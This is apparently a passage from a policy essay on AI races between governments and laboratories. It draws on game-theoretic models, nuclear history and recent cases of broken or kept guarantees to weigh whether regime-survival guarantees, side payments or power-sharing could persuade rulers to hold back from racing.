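AI companies face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the race takes 18 months. A common rule that served the laboratories' joint interests would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90%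 of the gap between these two outcomes, even when each laboratory still counts only its own share of the danger. This suggests that competition for the prize drives the race more than the laboratories' disregard for the danger to others.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

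Even a modest prize for winning an AI race can be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft undergraduate thesis, adds a race to Jones's model and assumes the loser consumes 70% as much as the winner. When the gap between the two sides is small, humanity's chance of survival is 25%, compared with 67% under a single planner. Faster growth makes the sides race less, because both expect to be rich and have more to lose.

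Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about shared danger. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses therefore makes itself safer, even if its rival keeps going for a while. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. When it is high, only holding back is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

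The main difference from the cancellation effect is whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. It does if the leader's system is the main source of danger, but not if a reckless rival will soon build an equally dangerous one. Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm can gain a lead before its rival notices.

People may also race harder than their interests justify once they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Once both players had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. A ruler who sees a rival pull ahead may react the same way, although the players were not risking their lives, as a ruler would be if the danger is extinction.

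### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of whether a shared danger restrains rulers. Before the first detonation in 1945, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Compton reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million.

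Fear of extinction may restrain a ruler, but one who expects to die soon anyway has little reason to fear a disaster that kills everyone. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Hitler was not pleased by the possibility that a nuclear chain reaction might turn the earth under his rule into a glowing star. Speer is not a very reliable witness, but this is the reaction we would expect if a shared danger aligned rulers with citizens. In March 1945, when Hitler was facing defeat and death, he ordered the destruction of Germany's own factories, bridges and railways.

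No ruler, democratic or autocratic, has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. American presidents accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and Soviet leaders withdrew from Afghanistan. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969 without using their nuclear weapons, as did India and Pakistan in 1999. Mao Zedong said in 1957 that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain, but when China acquired the bomb he promised not to use it first.

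They did so even though many of them had shelters. The United States built a command bunker inside Raven Rock Mountain in Pennsylvania and another for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, and the Soviet Union built deep bunkers in and around Moscow. There is no clear sign that these shelters made leaders willing to start a nuclear war. A bunker can protect a ruler's life but not the cities, armies and subjects that make ruling worthwhile. Rulers may therefore fear some disasters even when they would survive them.

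Rulers had other reasons not to use the bomb. Retaliation would have fallen on the attacker in particular, many people considered nuclear weapons immoral, and there was little to gain from a ruined enemy. AI dominance would offer a far larger reward if nothing went wrong.

Rulers were also much less careful about building nuclear weapons than about using them. By the mid-1980s, the world had more than 60,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Such a war would probably not have killed everyone, but Kennedy, an elected leader, knowingly ran a large risk of catastrophe rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

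An AI race is more like building nuclear arsenals than using them. The danger would grow through many decisions to train a larger model or skip a test, none of which would look like a decision to kill everyone. Cold War rulers had also seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas today's rulers would have to give up the gains from AI dominance because of a danger that nobody has seen.

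## Can rulers be persuaded to hold back by guarantees of their survival?

If a ruler would gain personally from winning an AI race, other governments could offer the ruler a personal reward for staying out of it. This is a side payment, meaning money, territory, status or assurances given to make an agreement acceptable. For a ruler who is already rich and mainly wants safety, the obvious side payment is a regime-survival guarantee, a promise by outside powers not to overthrow the government if the ruler holds back.

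### Paying the ruler or paying the country

Who receives a side payment can matter more than its size. In Jackson and Morelli's earlier example, the target of an attack will pay up to 10 for peace, and a ruler with a political bias of 3 will accept no less than 10. This assumes that the ruler keeps as large a share of the payment as of the spoils of war. If the payment went to the treasury and the ruler got only the usual share, the ruler would demand 30.

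| Ruler's political bias | Smallest payment that buys peace, if the ruler takes a conqueror's share | The same, if the ruler gets only the usual share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 50 |

The last column extends their example. With a bias of 3, a payment that favours the ruler prevents the war, but a payment to the whole country fails because the other side will not pay more than 10. A settlement that spreads the gains from AI evenly across a country is a payment of the second kind.

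In Jackson and Morelli's model, two unbiased countries can always agree on a payment that prevents war, as long as the recipient can be held to peace. With strong bias, they may be unable to agree. For example, a ruler with a bias of 4 wants a payment of 12.5, which is more than the other country would lose from war, so no payment works.

Moderate bias on both sides can have the same effect. A ruler with a bias of 1.4 would not start this war, but would gain enough from winning it that they would pay only 2 to avoid it. A rival with a bias of 2 would demand 5 to keep the peace, so they fight.

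### When a larger payment causes the war

These results depend on the recipient keeping the peace after taking the payment. If nothing enforces that promise, the payment itself has to make attacking unattractive. It favours peace by making the target poorer and giving the recipient more to lose, but it may also make the recipient more likely to win.

In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes a tenth of the loser's. One ruler is unbiased and the other has a bias of 4. Without a payment, the biased ruler attacks.

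| Payment | Recipient's chance of winning afterwards | Recipient's expected gain from attacking | Recipient's expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 | 15 | War |
| 8 | Just over 0.50 | 18.4 | 19.8 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.75 | 27 | 17.5 | War |

The payment of 10 fails because it buys enough strength to change the odds. A payment of 1.25 would have been enough if promises were binding, but since they aren't, the payment must be at least 6.25 even if it leaves the odds unchanged.

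An agreement that gives a rival advanced chips or access to the best models could improve the rival's odds of winning a later contest. If nobody can enforce the agreement, it is safer to offer medicine, money, prestige or assurances, which would help the rival less in that contest.

### How much must the ruler believe?

A guarantee of survival does not add to a ruler's military strength, but its value depends on how much the ruler believes it. Suppose, as in the earlier example with logarithmic utility, that a settlement is worth 6.91 to the ruler, victory 7.60 and defeat 0, and that personal safety is worth a further 7. Victory makes the ruler safe for certain, while the settlement does so only if the guarantor keeps its word. The table shows how likely the guarantor must be to keep its word for the ruler to accept the settlement.

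| Ruler's chance of winning the race | Trust needed if a broken promise costs the ruler only the promised safety | Trust needed if it costs the ruler everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In an even contest, a ruler may accept a guarantee they think is probably worthless, as long as betrayal would leave them no worse off than a settlement without one. The last column applies to a ruler who must first give up whatever has kept the guarantor away. That ruler must trust the guarantor much more, so an agreement should be easier to reach if both sides can keep their existing defences than if they must disarm first.

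A ruler who is well ahead needs the most convincing guarantee of all, but usually has the least to fear from foreigners.

### Four promises

Governments have made promises of this kind before, though only some of them were explicit guarantees.

| Case | What outsiders promised | What the other side gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | President Kennedy said the United States would not invade if Soviet missiles left under UN inspection | The Soviet Union removed the missiles, and later its bombers | No American invasion in Fidel Castro's lifetime, but sabotage and plots to kill him continued |
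| Libya, 2003 | An end to sanctions, normal relations and informal assurances | Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme and longer-range missiles and began destroying his chemical weapons | NATO bombed his forces during a revolt in 2011, and rebels killed him |
| North Korea, 1994 and 2005 | Fuel and reactors in 1994, and in 2005 a statement that the United States did not intend to attack | A freeze on plutonium production until 2002, then a promise to abandon nuclear weapons | A first nuclear test in 2006. The Kim family still rules |
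| Iran, 2015 and 2026 | Relief from sanctions in 2015, and in June 2026 a mutual promise not to use force | Most of its enriched uranium after 2015, and in 2026 an undertaking to dilute what it had | The United States left the first agreement in 2018. Fighting resumed three weeks after the second |

Kennedy's promise was the least formal of these and lasted the longest. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so its condition was never met, and American officials could have argued that they owed him nothing. But an invasion would have risked war with the Soviet Union, and President Nixon's government confirmed the understanding in 1970. Castro had conceded nothing, since the missiles belonged to the Soviet Union, and he was furious that it had removed them without consulting him.

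Gaddafi had no such protector. His nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb, so keeping it might not have saved him. Western governments could say that they had never promised to let him crush a revolt and that they intervened to protect civilians, but that distinction would have meant little to him. North Korea's foreign ministry said during the bombing that the 2003 agreement had been a way of disarming Libya before attacking it.

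North Korea's own experience is harder to interpret. The United States has not attacked it since the Korean War, whether or not an agreement was in force. North Korea could always have shelled Seoul in reply, and since 2006 it has also had nuclear weapons, so American promises may have added very little to its safety.

Iran is the most recent case and the most discouraging. The 2015 agreement limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief but did not guarantee its rulers' survival. In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. The strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and both attackers indicated that they wanted regime change.

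Less than four months later, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), each side promised not to start a war against the other and not to threaten or use force. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that they also promised not to interfere in each other's internal affairs, which comes close to a guarantee of the regime's survival.

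The rest of the bargain was lopsided. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them. A president can restore a waived sanction with a signature, but enriching uranium again takes time and working centrifuges. Small Wars Journal described the memorandum as a circuit breaker after an escalation that had nearly got out of control.

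Fighting resumed on 8 July after attacks by both sides. In August, PressTV's *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee, no war-ending deal* (2026), from Iranian state media, called for a binding, enforceable American commitment that would also cover Iran's allies. By 4 December, mediation had been largely stalled for weeks, according to Reuters' *Iranian president says Iran is ready for dialogue with US* (2026). The next day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Iran's foreign minister still called the memorandum an "available basis" for talks but wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks.

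Four cases cannot establish a rule, and each government had other reasons to act as it did. But they suggest that a guarantee's formality matters less than how much the guarantor would lose by breaking it. The conditional offer in Kennedy's letters lasted longer than a document that two presidents had signed.

### What Maduro's removal changed

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife in a night raid on Caracas and flew them to New York to face drug trafficking charges. ChinaFile's *How Will China Respond to Maduro's Capture?* (2026) reports that Trump then said the United States would temporarily "run" Venezuela, and that the Chinese government condemned the use of force against another country's president.

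The United States broke no guarantee to Maduro, because it had not promised him that he would survive. But the raid still showed other rulers how the United States might treat them. Trump boasted that Maduro had been in "a heavily fortified military fortress", as Newsroom Panama's *A Blast from the Past* (2026) reports. A ruler who had counted on guards and walls to deter attempts at removal would have to reconsider.

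Suppose a ruler is 80% sure that the United States would honour a promise to leave them alone. The ruler also thinks an American government that would break such a promise is three times as likely to remove a foreign leader as one that would keep it. By Bayes' rule, the seizure of Maduro reduces the ruler's confidence from 80% to 57%, and the killing of Khamenei eight weeks later reduces it to 31%. In an even contest, 31% is enough trust if the ruler would lose only the promised safety when betrayed, but too little if the ruler would first have to disarm.

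These events also made a credible guarantee more valuable. A ruler who saw little risk of an American raid would not have given up much to prevent one. After January 2026, weaker rulers had more reason to want protection but less reason to accept an American promise instead of weapons. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have nuclear weapons, so their views probably changed less.

In both countries, the ruler fell but much of the regime remained. Maduro's vice president took over from him, and Khamenei's son succeeded his father. Kaire suggests that Maduro's removal may even let Venezuelan insiders gain independence and influence. A promise to preserve a regime may therefore fail to protect the ruler it is meant to persuade, and insiders who expect to keep their posts have less reason to defend that ruler.

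A ruler might also want protection from the courts. SBS News' *It was a moment that stunned the world* (2026) describes experts' disagreement over how international law, including head-of-state immunity, applies to Maduro. Kaire expects rulers who fear international prosecution to go to greater lengths to stay in power. But a government can seldom promise immunity on behalf of foreign courts or even its own future prosecutors.

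### Promises from a state that may soon dominate

Advanced AI makes guarantees of survival harder to trust, as Oscar Delaney, an AI policy researcher, explains in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* States mostly keep treaties because they would lose trade, allies and military cooperation if they broke them. But the first state to build superintelligence might become so dominant that no other state could meaningfully constrain it, and it could then ignore its earlier promises. Its rivals can foresee this, so they may attack before it succeeds, even though they would be content to let it win if they could be sure of keeping their sovereignty and getting a share of the wealth.

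Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that sole possession of superintelligence would lead to such an advantage. One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because it is so difficult to reliably destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The reader's view agrees with Fearon's view of AGI.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest. If so, other states would keep some ability to punish a broken promise. Even then, Mazarr thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He proposes that they start by promising not to attack each other's AI programmes, then build on that with further measures.

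*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a leading state could make itself believed. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not "trample" another country, meaning use powerful AI to threaten that country's survival. They identify two difficulties. A penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a state that has become overwhelmingly strong, and intentions change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people who have it.

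Their formal model shows why some familiar gestures would fail. In the model, an aggressive state gains V from dominating its rival and suffers a penalty m for breaking its word, so it keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. If dominance is worth 100 to that state and it loses only 5 from a damaged reputation, its promise is worthless. Spending money now to show goodwill does not help, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount to keep its rival calm until it was ready to act.

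Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still hurt a dominant state, and for ways to make it impossible for that state to trample others. One option is to put assets in escrow with a third party, who can keep or destroy them if the United States breaks its promise. But a deposit worth 10% of today's economy would be only 0.01% of an economy a thousand times larger. AI chips might be a better deposit. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them after an attack. Another option is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest accept that both ideas are speculative and far outside current policy.

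The UN resolution that accompanied the 2015 agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic punishment. Any participant in the agreement could report a serious violation, and sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025, but the United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement in 2018. The precedent shows that strong states can design an automatic penalty for a weaker one. An AI guarantee would need a penalty that works even against the strongest state.

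Some of Patell and Guest's proposals need no new technology. The US government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, which set out how they want an AI system to behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and close the loopholes that allow presidents to delay telling most of its members about covert action. These measures would be too weak to reassure a rival who was certain of being trampled.

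Most rivals, however, are not certain that AI can provide a decisive advantage or that the United States would get it, and this is Patell and Guest's best reason for optimism. Suppose a ruler would start a preventive war if the chance of being trampled were above 10%, and would otherwise wait. The ruler thinks there is an even chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that the United States would then use it for trampling. The combined chance is 12.5%, so the ruler attacks. If American restraint lowers the chance of trampling at the last step from 50% to 35%, the combined chance falls below 9% and the ruler waits. For a ruler who was sure of the first two points, it would have to fall to 10% or less.

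Delaney suggests that AI might provide better ways to make commitments. Much better lie detection could show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign, but it would reveal only their intentions at the time, and an American president leaves office after eight years at most. Delaney also suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. That would bind later presidents too, but other governments would have to verify that nobody had retrained the system or secretly built another one. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make their systems refuse reliably.

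### Sharing power as well as benefits

A ruler who holds part of the power relies less on promises. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has studied how rapid progress in AI could lead to nuclear war, recommends early agreements to share both the power and the benefits that come from AI. He believes many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might not be satisfied with a share of the material gains. He also warns that rivals with different ideas of a fair division could each insist on their own and end up at war, which is a reason to discuss the division before anyone is close to winning.

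Cotton-Barratt does not specify what the parties would share. They could share votes in a body that licenses the largest training runs, or control of the world's advanced chips, with each party holding a fixed fraction. Either would appeal to a ruler in a way that cheap goods and medicine do not. A ruler could also use the chips to resist if the other side broke the agreement, so they would be a better safeguard than a vote, which a dominant state could ignore.

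But chips, like the transfer in Jackson and Morelli's example, can give the recipient the strength to attack. Handing them over gradually, with inspections at each stage, would reduce that danger. Power-sharing also depends on what the ruler wants, since half the power would do little to satisfy someone who cares only about supremacy.

An arrangement that shares power between governments may concentrate power within each country. If each government controlled its country's chips, an autocrat who accepted the arrangement would gain the tools to rule without soldiers or officials, and citizens could end up with less power than before.

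### Threats that no foreigner can remove

Even a perfectly reliable foreign guarantor can only make promises about its own actions. Khrushchev got Kennedy to promise not to invade Cuba, but two years later his own colleagues removed him from office, partly because of how he had handled the Cuban missile crisis. The United States supported the Shah of Iran until a revolution drove him out in 1979. Russia and Iran fought for years to keep Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria, but a rebel offensive overthrew him within two weeks in late 2024.

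Insiders have toppled more autocrats than foreigners have, so a promise not to invade addresses only the smaller part of a ruler's risk of losing power. Suppose that foreigners account for a fifth of that risk. If complete safety is worth 7 to the ruler, a perfect foreign guarantee is worth only 1.4. In the earlier example, the guarantee raises the ruler's break-even probability from 0.47 to 0.57, while a settlement that made the ruler completely safe would raise it to 0.95.

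Besides promising not to intervene, foreign governments could send troops to protect rulers, though their own voters might object and the troops might refuse to fire on a crowd. They could also supply surveillance systems, which would give rulers some of the safety they would expect from AI dominance, or offer a comfortable exile, as Russia did for Assad.

Exile is the least harmful of these offers, but rulers have reason to doubt it. President Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003 as part of an effort to end a civil war. Nigeria agreed to hand him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for crimes in Sierra Leone. Even a reliable offer discourages racing only if it is limited to rulers who have settled. If rulers who raced and lost could also accept it, it would make racing less risky.

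Survival guarantees would have limited value for the leaders of today's main AI powers. One would mean little to an American president, because no foreign army threatens to depose him. Public credit for a historic agreement might be a better incentive. Xi Jinping is more likely to fear a revolt or a split in the party than an invasion. An American promise not to support his opponents might have some value to him, but it would not protect him from his own colleagues.

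### Who pays for the ruler's safety?

The main moral objection to these guarantees is that they protect rulers while leaving citizens worse off. Foreign governments that promise to leave a dictator alone give up a chance to help the people he oppresses, and nobody asks those people whether they agree. *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy* describes what citizens may gain when a ruler lacks such protection. Since Maduro's removal, civil society has begun to re-emerge, opposition leaders have been returning and activists have taken to the streets.

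It is too early to say how much Venezuelans will gain. Berg (2026), in *Maduro Captured*, called the raid a significant tactical victory but said that only time would tell whether it led to democracy. Kaire warns that if regime insiders emerge stronger, the economic opening the United States is demanding could make repression worse. Libyans endured years of civil war after Gaddafi's death. Citizens may therefore lose less than the objection supposes when foreigners decline to overthrow their ruler.

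Citizens also benefit from avoiding the race. In the logarithmic example, a settlement is worth 6.91 to them and an even contest 3.80. They should prefer the settlement, even with their ruler secure in office, unless keeping that ruler is as bad for them as losing about 95% of their wealth. If the race carries a risk of extinction, they should tolerate even greater harm from the ruler. But this calculation assumes that the ruler passes on the citizens' share of the new wealth. A ruler with automated police and a foreign guarantee would have little reason to do so.

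This is a good argument for making guarantees narrow. Foreign governments can promise not to invade while refusing to supply tools of repression or send back exiles. They can also set an end date for the guarantee and require that part of the country's share of the wealth be paid directly to citizens. Each condition makes the guarantee less attractive to the ruler, so negotiators would have to decide how much protection for citizens they could insist on before the ruler preferred to race for AI dominance.

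Guarantees may also encourage threats, because if only dangerous rulers receive them, other rulers have a reason to become dangerous. Jackson and Morelli conclude that the possibility of payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war by rewarding countries for choosing aggressive leaders. Patell and Guest raise a similar concern about AI, that once the United States could bind itself convincingly, adversaries might try to force it into commitments it should not make. Iran's demand for protection for its allies shows how the list of commitments adversaries demand can grow.

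Patell and Guest propose developing ways to commit to meeting only reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. If the United States made that commitment to every country, a ruler would gain nothing by threatening to build a dangerous AI system. Patell and Guest argue that restraint also benefits the United States, since a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would do it severe harm even if it won. A government that had no wish to invade gives up little by promising not to, whereas a ruler who is paid can demand more money later.
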